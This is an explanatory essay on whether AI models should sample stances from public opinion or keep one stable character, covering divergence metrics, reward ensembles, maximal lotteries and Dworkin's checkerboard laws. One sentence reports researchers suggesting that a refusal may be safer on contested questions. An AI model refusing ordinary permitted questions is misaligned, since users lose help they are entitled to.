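# Drawing an AI's stances from population opinion, and whether a stable character can survive it

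## What it means to draw an AI's answers from a population's opinions

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer many questions on which reasonable people disagree. Developers have to decide how the systems should respond. One proposal is to draw answers in proportion to public opinion, so that if 60% of a population hold a view, the system gives that view 60% of the time and the opposing view 40% of the time. The idea comes from research on pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI systems reflect the variety of human values rather than a single average. However, a person who took a new side each time a question came up would seem to have no convictions, and perhaps the same is true of a machine. Whether it is, and whether the only solution is one settled set of values, depends a good deal on what the system draws and how often.

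Suppose 60% of a country's adults favour compulsory voting and 40% oppose it. Asked whether voting should be compulsory, a distributional system would say "yes" to about 60% of users and "no" to the rest, each time as its own stance (the side a system takes on a contested question). An Overton system would present both positions in a single response, giving the case for higher turnout and the case for the freedom to stay at home. A steerable system would answer from whatever perspective the user names, so it would say "no" when asked for a libertarian view and "yes" when asked for the view of someone who sees voting as a civic duty. A committed system would give everyone the same stance, such as support for compulsory voting. A system could instead give a second-order answer, reporting the 60/40 split itself without taking a side.

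### Definitions of the three kinds of pluralism

The names for the first three systems come from *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which gave the field its common vocabulary. Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. A model has this property if its response covers every reasonable answer to a query. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Steerable pluralism requires a model's response to a query to faithfully reflect a given attribute, such as a value or a school of thought.

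Distributional pluralism is the property at issue here. For a given prompt x, the model must be as likely to give answer y as the reference population G, the group of people whose spread of opinion it should match. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, write the condition as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where P_M is the model's probability of giving answer y, P_H is the share of people who give it, and g stands for the chosen reference group.

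Somebody has to choose the population. Sorensen and colleagues ask who that would be for a general system like ChatGPT, and they note that for many open-ended questions nobody has collected the response frequencies. The choice also affects what a good match means. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that reverses the two groups' opinions still matches the overall 50/50 split.

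### Measuring the match

Researchers often score the match with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. For distributions P and Q with average A = ½(P + Q),

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖A) + ½ KL(Q‖A), where KL(P‖A) = Σ P(y) log [P(y)/A(y)].

In the voting example, the population is (0.6, 0.4), a system that always answers "yes" is (1, 0), and the average of the two is (0.8, 0.2). With logarithms to base 2, the population's term is 0.6 log(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.2), or about 0.151, and the system's term is log(1/0.8), or about 0.322. The divergence is the mean of these two terms, about 0.236 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A system that flips a fair coin would score about 0.007, far closer to the public, though it has no information about public opinion.

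Some papers report the square root of the divergence, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is about 0.49 for the committed system. Others use natural logarithms, which reduce the divergence to 0.164. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask researchers to state both the quantity and the logarithm base. They also warn against relying on one number. If people split 70/20/10 over three answers and a model splits 70/30/0, only a tenth of the probability has moved, but the model never gives an answer that one person in ten holds.

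Sorensen and colleagues used the distance to compare models before and after alignment training, the stage that turns a raw predictor of text into a helpful assistant. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance to the opinions of the US public rose from 0.36 to 0.52. It also rose in almost every other comparison, with one exception for GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire. Ordinary assistant training had moved these older models away from the public's distribution of opinions.

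### Where a model's variation comes from

A language model builds a response one token (a word or part of one) at a time. At each step it scores every token it could produce next. A formula converts the scores into probabilities, and the software usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore yield many different responses. *Beyond One Output* (2026), which starts from this fact, is an interview study of how thirteen researchers handle this variation.

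Temperature is a number T that divides the scores before they are converted to probabilities, so a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). Suppose a model must answer "yes" or "no", and its probabilities at T = 1 are 60% and 40%. Lowering T to 0.5 widens the split to 69% and 31%, raising it to 2 narrows the split to 55% and 45%, and near zero the model answers "yes" every time. Temperature adds no information about public opinion, so the answers match that opinion only if the underlying scores already do.

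Sampling tokens at random also need not make the stance random. Two responses may share hardly a sentence and still both favour compulsory voting. The probability of a stance is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that express it, and that sum can be close to 100% even when the wording changes every time. A system can therefore stay committed to one view while running at an ordinary temperature.

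Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* that the gap between describing a distribution and sampling from it can be wide. They told GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and ran it 200 times at temperature 1. It answered A every time. They also had the model imitate described people while answering questions from US opinion surveys, asking each question 50 times per person. In 57% of the person-question pairs, all 50 answers were the same.

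Raising the temperature does not fix this. On some of their tasks, the scores of the two leading options were 14 or more units apart. Recovering a 70/30 split from a gap of 14 would take a temperature near 17, but the interface allowed at most 2. Some newer models do not let developers adjust the temperature at all. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models*, a developer posted an error message that gave the default of 1 as the only valid value. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores.

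Yet when Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe the 70/30 distribution in a single call, it did so correctly. On 100 survey questions, asking once for the whole distribution of opinion came more than twice as close to the real results as pooling answers from 100 imitated people. Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, had found instead that repeated sampling beat direct description when the older GPT-3.5 judged whether texts were offensive or abusive. The tasks explain at least part of the difference. Sampling did better mainly on texts where all the human annotators agreed, and a model that repeats one answer scores well on those. The survey questions are more like the texts on which annotators disagreed.

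A system that reliably splits its answers 60/40 would probably need a model to estimate the split and ordinary software to make the random draw, because models are poor at choosing randomly. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o returned 42 in 78% of calls. A developer would have to deliberately build a system that draws its stances from public opinion, and variation in a chatbot's phrasing is not evidence that anyone has done so.

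For the same reason, a good score for matching opinion may measure something users never see. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) presents a method that combines the perspectives of many invented people and cut the Jensen-Shannon score by 8.4% to 26.4% compared with an earlier method. The researchers computed the model's answer distributions from its probabilities for the first token of an answer. Wu and Bodhwani caution that researchers should not treat such probabilities, sampled answers and a model's own estimate of the percentages as interchangeable.

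### How long a drawn stance lasts

The formal definition covers one prompt at a time. It specifies how often the AI should say "yes" to compulsory voting, but not whether its answer today must be connected to yesterday's or to its answer on a related question, so very different designs can satisfy it.

In per-query sampling, the system draws a new stance for every question, independently of its earlier answers. In whole-outlook sampling, it draws one person's complete set of views and keeps them for a conversation, for all of a user's questions, or longer. A developer could even make a single permanent draw for the whole system. That draw would be fair to both sides of a 60–40 split, but every user would then hear the same side, and nobody could tell the system from one committed to that view.

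The unit of the draw determines who can run into a change of stance. If two independent draws each come out "yes" with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), which presents a training method against flattery in chatbots, uses this formula to check that a model does not pick its verdicts arbitrarily, a habit the paper calls extremely undesirable. For a 60/40 question the result is 0.36 + 0.16, or 52%, barely better than a coin. The chance of hearing opposite stances is the remaining 48%:

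| The system draws a stance for | Same question twice in one conversation | One user, two conversations | Two users |
|---|---|---|---|
| each query | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| each conversation | 0% | 48% | 48% |
| each user | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| the whole system, once | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The worry about character is strongest for the first row, where the stance can change from one message to the next and a user who asks three times has a 72% chance of hearing both sides. With longer units, the stance does stay fixed for a time, and the dispute is over whether that time is long enough. Keeping it fixed takes work even within a conversation. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a second model to check each new line from a simulated person for conflicts with that person's earlier lines.

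### Coherence, predictability, exploitability and character

People who complain that a system changes its mind tend to treat several faults as one. Four properties need separate definitions, because a system can have one without another.

A coherent set of verdicts contains no contradictions or cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), and it treats like cases alike. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) separates whether an agent applies its moral framework coherently from which framework it should have. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) likewise tests the structure of an agent's choices without assuming a moral theory. One of its measures, decisiveness, falls when an agent gives opposite treatment in indistinguishable runs. Changing the temperature alone shifted the rate of violations by up to 48 percentage points.

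Predictability is how well people can predict what the system will do. If a system answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time, people can predict that about 600 of 1,000 answers will be "yes", but their best guess about any single answer will be wrong 40% of the time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for how well an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success. It measures repeatability separately, as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. If p is instead the share of "yes" answers, a fixed stance scores 1 and a 60/40 stance scores 0.04.

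A system is exploitable if others can profit from the way it chooses, at its expense or that of its principals, the people or firms it acts for. Character consists of values and dispositions that stay stable across situations and over time. *Springdrift* (2026), a design for long-running AI agents, distinguishes character, which constrains behaviour across contexts and sessions, from instructions, which apply in a particular context. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) gives the example of a policy institute that acquires an agent advertised as utilitarian. The institute should be able to count on utilitarian choices across a wide range of cases, including those with no correct answer independent of one's perspective.

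A system can have some of these properties without the others. One that always favours compulsory voting and always opposes any law that obliges people to vote is predictable but contradicts itself. One that adopts a real person's consistent outlook at the start of each conversation may be coherent throughout, even though users couldn't have predicted which outlook it would adopt. A purchasing agent with stable, consistent values is still exploitable if sellers can find out the highest price it will pay. An agent with a stable character can also decide close calls at random, if it consistently values fairness between the two sides.

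### Simulating, advising and acting

How much this matters depends on the use. Social scientists use language models to stand in for survey respondents, a practice known as silicon sampling, and Sorensen and colleagues name simulated populations and trial runs of surveys among the main applications of distributional pluralism. In these uses, the answers are supposed to vary. A simulated electorate in which every voter favours compulsory voting would be wrong, and nobody expects a thousand simulated respondents to share one character.

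Advice is different, because a person who asks for it usually gets one answer. The 60/40 proportion exists only across users, and the asker never sees the others. Sorensen and colleagues place advice under Overton pluralism, partly because models already give confident but inconsistent advice that affects people's judgment. Their paper therefore offers little support for giving advice-seekers randomly drawn opinions.

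An agent also takes actions itself, such as issuing a refund or changing a database. Rabanser and colleagues note that inconsistent approvals and denials erode users' trust, and that an agent which varies its sequence of actions is harder to audit. Sorensen and colleagues accept that randomness is unwelcome where a model's behaviour needs tight control, and say that distributional pluralism may be the wrong aim in settings such as customer support. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs. Suppose a benefits office ran a per-query sampler on an eligibility question that split its caseworkers 60/40. For any two applicants with identical files, there would again be a 48% chance that the agent approved one and refused the other.

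## The case for answering in proportion to opinion

The case for distributional pluralism starts from the way developers usually train assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick which of two responses they prefer. A separate reward model learns to score the preferred responses higher, and the assistant learns to produce responses that score well. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) note in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that the datasets typically keep only the majority's choice for each pair. If three of five people preferred response A, the training data look the same as if all five had. Sorensen and colleagues object that this treats human variation as noise, when it is information about what people value.

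### How training loses a minority

Even when the data keep the split, training can remove it. The standard model of such comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that people prefer A to B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. A 60/40 split therefore puts "yes" ahead of "no" by log 1.5, or about 0.41. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of research that analyses training as a kind of voting, give a formula for the ideal result of training:

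π(y) ∝ π_base(y) exp(β r(y))

Here π_base(y) is the probability of answer y before this stage, r(y) is its score, and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose the assistant starts equally likely to answer "yes" and "no". With β = 1 it ends at exactly 60/40, with β = 5 it answers "yes" 88% of the time, and with β = 10 it does so 98% of the time. Halpern and colleagues call this narrowing preference collapse. How often the assistant still gives the minority answer depends on β, a training setting unrelated to public opinion.

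This is a sound criticism of training, but it doesn't settle how a system should use the preserved information. A system that keeps track of the 60/40 split can draw a stance from it, but reporting the split gives the user more information.

### Minorities and shared errors

If a million people ask a committed assistant about compulsory voting, all of them hear that it is a good idea, although 40% of the public disagree. An assistant that samples its answers in proportion to public opinion would give about 400,000 of them the opposing answer. Sorensen and colleagues argue that AI systems should reflect and support human diversity, which many societies value for its own sake. They also argue that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation. Their other arguments, such as the one for letting users adapt a system to their own values, support pluralism in general and apply at least as well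 to steerable systems.

The point about deliberation favours an Overton response over sampling, because a user who asks a sampler once hears only one view.

Proportional answers also reproduce the worst of public opinion. If 2% of people hold a cruel or dangerous view, about 20,000 of the million users would hear the assistant express it as its own. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that developers might draw only from reasonable answers. Someone then has to decide which views are reasonable and apply the same decision to every query, so even a sampler with this safeguard relies on some fixed values.

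The argument about errors concerns algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision makers rely on the same algorithm. Sorensen and colleagues make this argument in one sentence, citing earlier research that monoculture increases unfairness. If ten landlords screen tenants with the same committed model and it wrongly rejects an applicant, all ten turn her away. If the model instead drew a fresh verdict each time, with a 40% chance of rejecting her, the chance of ten rejections would be 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000.

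This applicant does benefit, but random draws spread errors out without making them rarer. Ten draws still produce four wrong rejections on average. A committed model with a 60% chance of judging her correctly would produce the same average, because it would make no mistakes 60% of the time and ten mistakes otherwise. If the majority verdict is right more than 60% of the time, the committed model makes fewer mistakes overall. Random draws also don't correct errors made before the verdict. A model that misreads her income will misread it for all ten landlords. If landlords used different models, each with its own stable standards, applicants could get some of the same protection without any model treating identical applicants differently.

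### Training a model to match opinion

A model trained only to predict text has some tendency to match the people who wrote it. Sorensen and colleagues explain that such a model does best in training by giving each continuation as often as it occurs. Later training weakens this tendency, as the Gemma comparison showed. Sorensen (2025) adds in the dissertation *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* that later training also makes models repeat themselves on questions with many valid answers. Sorensen presents an alternative, Spectrum Tuning, which trains models on more than 40 datasets that require varied answers, and reports that it improves both several kinds of pluralism and the ability to follow instructions.

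Developers can also train directly on survey results. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) did this with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model that Meta released in 2024. One of the 1,506 survey questions was what priority the US government should give to spending more on education. The public's answers were 53.8% "a top priority", 34.0% "important, but not a top priority", 8.2% "a lower priority" and 3.9% "should not be done". Jo trained the model to give each answer letter with a probability that matched the share of the public who chose that answer.

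Jo measured the result with the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale of answers, to match the survey. On questions the model had not seen, the average distance was 0.13, against 0.22 for the original model. Using the single best temperature for all questions gave 0.17. Choosing a separate temperature for each question gave 0.11, but this requires already having the survey results that the model is meant to estimate.

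The improvement carried over between subjects. Jo trained versions of the model on one of eight topics each and tested them on the others, and they improved in nearly every case. Training on politics, for example, brought answers about trust in institutions much closer to the public's. However, the model trained on opinions became less accurate on a test of general knowledge. In a second experiment, Jo trained the model on survey answers from the game show *Family Feud*. That version got better at general knowledge, but it cut off about a third of its short stories and told jokes without punchlines. The evidence comes from one tiny model, and larger ones may be less affected. Still, developers who train an assistant to match opinion cannot assume that the rest of its behaviour will stay the same.

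### Estimating opinion without survey data

Many questions have never been surveyed. The method in *Demographic Pluralism* estimates opinion when a question is asked, without training on survey answers. A model first selects attributes relevant to the question and country, such as age, education or religion. The software forms groups from these attributes and estimates each group's size by multiplying national percentages, as if the attributes were independent. A model then invents a typical person for each group and writes several perspectives such people might hold. Another model predicts a distribution of answers for each perspective, and the software averages the predictions within each group and then across groups.

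The researchers tested this on 28,763 pairs of a country and a question, covering 131 countries. Across four prediction models, the average Jensen-Shannon distance was 0.27 to 0.29, compared with 0.33 to 0.36 for an earlier method that combines models trained on different communities. Using several perspectives per group allows for disagreement among people who share an age, a religion and a level of education. In a test on the countries with individual survey records, using only one perspective per group raised the distance from 0.21 to 0.31.

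These distances are sizeable. With logarithms to base 2, a system that answered "yes" about 87% of the time on a 60/40 question would score a distance of 0.27. Although the method estimates what a whole population thinks, it worked better when it counted every group equally than when it weighted groups by their share of the population, apparently because its predictions for larger groups were less accurate. The researchers do not present equal weighting as a general rule of fairness, and they warn against using the estimates in place of surveys or consultation.

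### Building an ensemble of reward models

Halpern and colleagues (2025) change the reward model instead, replacing the single reward with an ensemble of reward functions whose weights add up to one. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the rewards that prefer A (p̂) equals the share of people who prefer A (p). The error is the average of (p̂ − p)² over prompts and pairs of responses. If people split 60/40 on a pair, a single reward that sides with the 60% has a p̂ of 1, so its error on that pair is (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16.

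Halpern and colleagues prove that an ensemble of on the order of 1/ε reward functions is enough to reduce the error to ε. A simple calculation shows why. If we pick k people at random and give each a reward function that reproduces their preferences, the share of the k who prefer A will differ by chance from the true share p. The expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 people, the expected error is at most 0.01 whatever the size of the population, and at least one group of 25 must have an error no higher than the average.

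The result is weaker than it sounds because ε is a squared error. An ε of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 10 percentage points. Reducing the typical error to one point requires an ε of 0.0001 and, by the same calculation, 2,500 rewards.

A good ensemble exists, but Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated one is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt (unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt). Their practical method adds one reward at a time, training each new one on what the ensemble still gets wrong. On four preference datasets, two to four rewards were enough to beat the best possible score for any single reward that always picks a side, and the gains levelled off at around six.

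A developer can train a separate assistant on each reward and choose one of them at random. Each assistant then ranks responses consistently, which makes this closer to whole-outlook sampling than to a fresh draw for every question. However, an ensemble can match the percentage of the public holding each view and still consist of outlooks that no real person has. If half the public favour compulsory voting and half favour a wealth tax, the data look the same whether the same people hold both views or nobody does. Halpern and colleagues accept this limitation, since their data do not record which person made which choice.

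They also prove that developers can remove rewards with extreme preferences while keeping some calibration. This could help exclude cruel or dangerous views, but the guarantee is weak at realistic levels of error. With ε = 0.01, under one version of the theorem, a reward counts as an outlier only if its rate of disagreement with people is more than three times that of the best possible reward, plus 40 percentage points. If the best possible reward disagrees with a randomly chosen person 20% of the time, the threshold is 100%, so no reward can count as an outlier.

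### Who wants an assistant to work this way

The proposals for distributional pluralism are much more modest than the arguments for it might suggest. Besides simulations and surveys, Sorensen and colleagues recommend it for studying the internet as a record of culture, for creative work, and for predicting what drivers might do. In the driving case, the model predicts other people's behaviour rather than choosing its own, so the example is consistent with their warning against randomness where developers need tight control.

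Halpern and colleagues suggest sampling from their ensemble mainly for generating images, writing stories and making recommendations, where repetition is a nuisance. For highly contested questions, they say a neutral answer is often safer, or a refusal when necessary. They do not want the model to express its own opinion or to mirror the population. Jo's examples are forecasting a vote on a Californian ballot measure and generating book reviews as mixed as human ones.

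None of these researchers proposes that an assistant should choose its political or moral stances by lot, or that an agent should act on stances chosen that way. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It proposes a voting rule as a general replacement for RLHF. The rule sometimes uses chance, but not on most questions with a clear majority. Anyone defending sampling for an assistant or an agent has to turn to more general arguments for chance in collective decisions, from social choice theory (the mathematical study of voting) and from philosophy.

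### Random dictatorship

Random dictatorship is an egalitarian voting rule, despite its name. It picks one person at random and adopts that person's choice, so each view's chance of winning equals its share of supporters. If 60% of people support compulsory voting and the rest oppose it, the rule produces a "yes" 60% of the time. A system that samples its stance on a question from accurate survey results is applying this rule to that question.

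Drawing one ballot at random gives nobody a reason to lie about their preferences. A person's ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then that person gets whatever it names, so it is best to name one's real favourite. In *Manipulation of Schemes That Mix Voting with Chance*, Allan Gibbard (1977) showed that with three or more options, this rule, called random dictatorship, is the only one that has this property, treats all voters alike, and never picks an option when everyone prefers some other one. The result could matter for AI if people knew that their survey answers would steer a popular assistant, since organised groups would then have a motive to exaggerate under a rule without this property.

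On yes-or-no questions, however, majority rule is just as safe from strategic voting, because people who vote for the side they oppose can only help it win. Gibbard's result therefore gives no reason to prefer a 60/40 random draw to always giving the majority's answer on a question such as compulsory voting.

Random dictatorship also never selects a compromise that is nobody's first choice. Suppose half the public want fines for people who do not vote, and half want no duty to vote at all. On a scale where a person's favourite is worth 1 and the opposite extreme is worth 0, everyone rates a duty without fines at 0.9. Random dictatorship gives each person an expected value of 0.5, while this compromise would give everyone 0.9.

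### Whether a lottery would be fair

John Broome's *Fairness* (1990) defends lotteries. Broome argues that people sometimes have a claim to a good, meaning that others owe it to them, and that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. When two patients have equal claims to a single kidney, one must go without. A lottery at least gives each patient a chance of the kidney, which Broome regards as a partial substitute for the kidney itself. Fairness is only one consideration, and others can outweigh it.

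This reasoning applies to an AI's stances only if people have a claim to hear their opinions from the system, and only if the system cannot satisfy everyone at once. In conversation it usually can satisfy everyone, because one response can present both sides. An agent deciding on a benefit must either pay it or refuse it, but then the people with claims are the applicants, not the people who have opinions about their cases. In the benefits office described earlier, two applicants with identical files have equal claims, so if there was enough money for both, an agent that paid one and refused the other would be unfair by Broome's standard. If the office could afford to pay only one, a lottery would be fair, but it would give the applicants equal chances regardless of how the caseworkers were split.

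### Maximal lotteries

The rule that Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose uses chance more sparingly. It works from a margin matrix, which records the result of every head-to-head vote between two options. Their example involves three people choosing a colour. Ana ranks red first, then blue, then green. Bob ranks green, red, blue, and Carla ranks blue, green, red. Each entry in the matrix is the number of people who prefer the colour in that row minus the number who prefer the colour in that column:

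| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **Blue** | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Green** | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Among three people choosing a colour, red beats blue by two votes to one, blue beats green, and green beats red. Each person's preferences are consistent, but the majority's form a cycle, so any colour would lose to one of the others.

A lottery gives each option a probability. The average margin between a colour drawn from lottery p and one drawn from lottery q is pᵀMq, where M is the matrix. A lottery p is maximal if this average is never negative, whatever q is. Giving each colour a probability of one third is maximal because it ties with every alternative, but always choosing red is not, because it loses to always choosing green.

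If 100 people split 60/40 in favor of compulsory voting, "yes" beats "no" by 20 votes. Suppose one system says "yes" with probability p and another always says "yes". The first system's margin against the second is 0 when it says "yes" and −20 when it says "no", so its average margin is −20(1 − p), which is negative unless p = 1. The only maximal lottery is therefore to always say "yes", and the same is true at 51/49. In general, an option that beats every other option head to head receives all of the probability, as Halpern and colleagues explain in their 2026 survey. A yes-or-no question always has such an option unless the public splits exactly in half. Maximal lotteries are random only when majorities form a cycle or tie.

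### Training towards a maximal lottery

Developers can train a model in this direction with Nash learning from human feedback, which sets up a game between two models. Both answer the same prompt, and a model of human preferences estimates which answer a randomly chosen person would prefer. Training aims for a model that no opponent can beat more than half the time, usually by having the model play against versions of itself. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the ideal solution of this game is a maximal lottery. In practice, developers also penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, so the result only approximates a maximal lottery.

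They compared a method of this kind with RLHF on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using 2,048 artificial comparisons of colours in each test. When the preferences formed a cycle like the one above, the lottery method produced each colour about a third of the time. RLHF converged on a single colour, green in that run, although the preferences favoured it no more than the other two.

In another test, two people out of five ranked red first, green second and blue third, while the other three ranked blue first, red second and green third. The lottery method almost always answered blue, the majority's favourite, and RLHF almost always answered red. RLHF in effect gives an option one point each time a person ranks it above another option, so red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. When the researchers removed green, which nobody had ranked first, RLHF switched to blue. These tests show real faults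 in RLHF, but in most of them the fix was to follow the majority more closely, and the method that did better was no more random than RLHF.

Another argument for Nash learning concerns welfare. Halpern and colleagues describe results on distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit any policy could give people to the average benefit the chosen policy gives them. Comparisons do not show how strongly people feel, so some loss is unavoidable. When people's choices track their interests closely, Nash learning keeps distortion as low as any method can with comparison data. Ordinary reward learning can have about twice as much distortion, or more. Maximal lotteries have the same guarantee as Nash learning, so it does not support answering "no" 40% of the time on a 60/40 question.

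Even in a cycle, a maximal lottery need not match the spread of opinion. Suppose 40% of a population rank the colours as Ana does, 35% as Carla does and 25% as Bob does. Red now beats blue by 30 percentage points, blue beats green by 50, and green beats red by 20. The maximal lottery gives each colour a probability in proportion to the margin between the other two:

| Population | Random dictatorship | Maximal lottery |
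|---|---|---|
| 60% "yes", 40% "no" | "yes" 60%, "no" 40% | "yes" 100% |
| Ana, Bob and Carla | one third each | one third each |
| 40% like Ana, 35% like Carla, 25% like Bob | red 40%, blue 35%, green 25% | red 50%, blue 20%, green 30% |

More people rank blue first than green, yet green gets the higher probability. The two rules agreed on Ana, Bob and Carla only because the three rankings were equally common.

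## The case for one stable character with reconciled values

Defenders of a stable character want a system to apply one set of values to every query, with the conflicts between those values already settled. They object to an assistant drawing its stances at random, which a developer might consider harmless even if no voting rule requires it. They argue that people cannot trust a system without such settled values, that it has no real reasons for its answers, and that it treats like cases differently. Each argument rules out somewhat different designs.

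### Trust

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that trusting any autonomous agent, human or machine, requires confidence that its values are both reasonable and coherent. Its values are reasonable if they fall within the range a pluralistic society can accept, and coherent if its values in one choice fit with its values in another. An agent could choose reasonably every time and still be incoherent. People cannot plan around an agent if its choice in one situation doesn't help them predict its choice in a similar one.

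One test of fit, from the philosopher Caspar Hare, is that an agent that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B, except in unusual cases. If an agent would rather fund a basic clinic than repair a road, it should still choose the clinic when the clinic has better equipment. Ajayi and colleagues care more about new cases than about consistency in old ones, and they found that current models often fail tests of this kind. It is easy to fit a utility function (a numerical score for each outcome) to a fixed list of past choices, but the function is useful only if it also predicts the next choice.

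Developers can test only a small share of the situations a system will meet, so they depend on its choices being coherent. If they are, the tested cases are evidence about the untested ones. Ajayi and colleagues therefore think that coherence is probably necessary for an agent to act safely in situations unlike its training. *Incoherent by Design?* makes the related claim that developers cannot reliably align a system with human values if it has no stable commitments of its own.

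Per-query sampling removes the evidence that one stance gives about another. Suppose 60% of the public favour compulsory voting, 50% favour fining people who do not vote, and everyone who favours fines also favours compulsory voting. Five in six supporters of compulsory voting then favour fines, so learning that a person supports compulsory voting raises the chance that she favours fines from 50% to 83%. With a per-query sampler, the chance stays at 50% because each stance is drawn independently.

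Whole-outlook sampling restores the 83% for as long as the system keeps the outlook. The trust argument therefore counts against short-lived stances more than against random selection. A user who needs help with one conversation may get all the predictability she wants, but a firm that runs the system in thousands of conversations gets much less.

An agent with incoherent values can still be trusted on some tasks, so Ajayi and colleagues go too far when they say that trusting one would be impossible. A patient can trust a surgeon whose opinions about voting change every week, because those opinions don't affect the operation. An assistant could likewise randomise its stance on compulsory voting and remain reliable about tax forms. Their argument is strongest where a stance guides action, as in the benefits office, or where the same values must cover untested cases.

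### Reasons and sincerity

If 60% of the public think voting should be compulsory, an AI that draws its stances at random from public opinion will take that view about 60% of the time. When a user asks why, it can give the usual reasons, that turnout would rise and politicians would give more attention to the poor. But those reasons did not lead to its answer, and it would have defended the freedom to stay at home just as fluently if the draw had gone the other way. It gave the answer because many people hold the view and the draw happened to pick it, which gives the user very little reason to agree.

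If the developer hides the draw, the system is insincere, because users will assume that the reasons it gives are what determined its stance. Disclosure solves this part of the problem. When a debating club assigns sides by coin toss, nobody feels deceived, because everyone knows that the speakers did not choose. A sampler could likewise announce that it was presenting a randomly selected view, but it would then no longer be giving a stance of its own, and the user might sensibly ask for the other side as well.

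Disclosure does not make the system easier to correct. Suppose the case for compulsory voting rests partly on a turnout figure, and a user shows that the figure is wrong. A system whose view depended on the figure should become less confident. A sampler draws again from the same 60/40 split, so 40% of the users who first heard "yes" will now hear "no", whether they offered a good argument, a bad one or none. Those users cannot tell whether the answer changed because of their argument or because the system drew again. To change how the system answers in general, they would have to change public opinion or persuade the developer to choose a different population.

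Whole-outlook sampling does better within a conversation. The outlook includes beliefs that support its stances, so a user can challenge those beliefs and the system can revise its stances. But the next conversation starts with a newly sampled outlook, so the correction is lost.

A defender of sampling could reply that a committed model also gets its stance from something that isn't a reason, namely its training. But where a view comes from matters less than whether its holder responds to argument. People get much of their politics from their parents, yet they can still abandon those views when they learn that they rest on a mistake. A committed system that repeats its stance whatever anyone says is as bad in this respect as a sampler. The argument therefore supports stances that depend on reasons, and a system with such stances will sometimes change them.

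### Checkerboard laws

The argument from equal treatment comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. In *Law's Empire* (1986), he imagined legislatures that settle moral disputes by dividing up the cases, and he called the results checkerboard laws. Because the British disagree about abortion, for example, Parliament could make it a crime for women born in even years and legal for those born in odd years. *Dworkin on the Value of Integrity* (Crowe, 2007) quotes this example and another, in which Alabama forbids racial discrimination on buses but permits it in restaurants.

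A law could easily match a 60/40 split in public opinion on compulsory voting by making voting compulsory for citizens whose identity number ends in a digit from 0 to 5 and optional for everyone else. If the final digits are evenly spread, 60% of citizens would live under the rule that 60% of the public want. A system that draws a stance for each user produces the same pattern, using a random number instead of an identity number.

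Dworkin thought that most people would reject checkerboard laws on principle, and he looked for the reason by elimination. He first ruled out unfairness, since he considered a political process fair if it gives each person or group a roughly equal share of control over decisions. As Westmoreland (1991) explains in *Dworkin and Legal Pragmatism*, a checkerboard law meets this standard because it accurately reflects how opinion is divided.

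Justice, in Dworkin's sense, concerns outcomes, and a checkerboard law does fairly well by that standard too. Whichever side is right about abortion, the split law produces fewer injustices than a complete victory for the wrong side. So people who do not yet know which side will win have no reason of justice to rule out such laws in advance. Dworkin compares the choice to rescuing prisoners from a tyrant. If rescuers can save only some of them, justice hardly requires leaving them all behind, even if it is a matter of luck who goes free.

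Perhaps people object because legislators should not vote for what they believe to be unjust. *Foolish Consistency* (Peters, 1996) reports Dworkin's answer that people would still object if a computer programmed with opinion poll results had generated the law and no legislator had to vote for it. His example closely resembles distributional pluralism.

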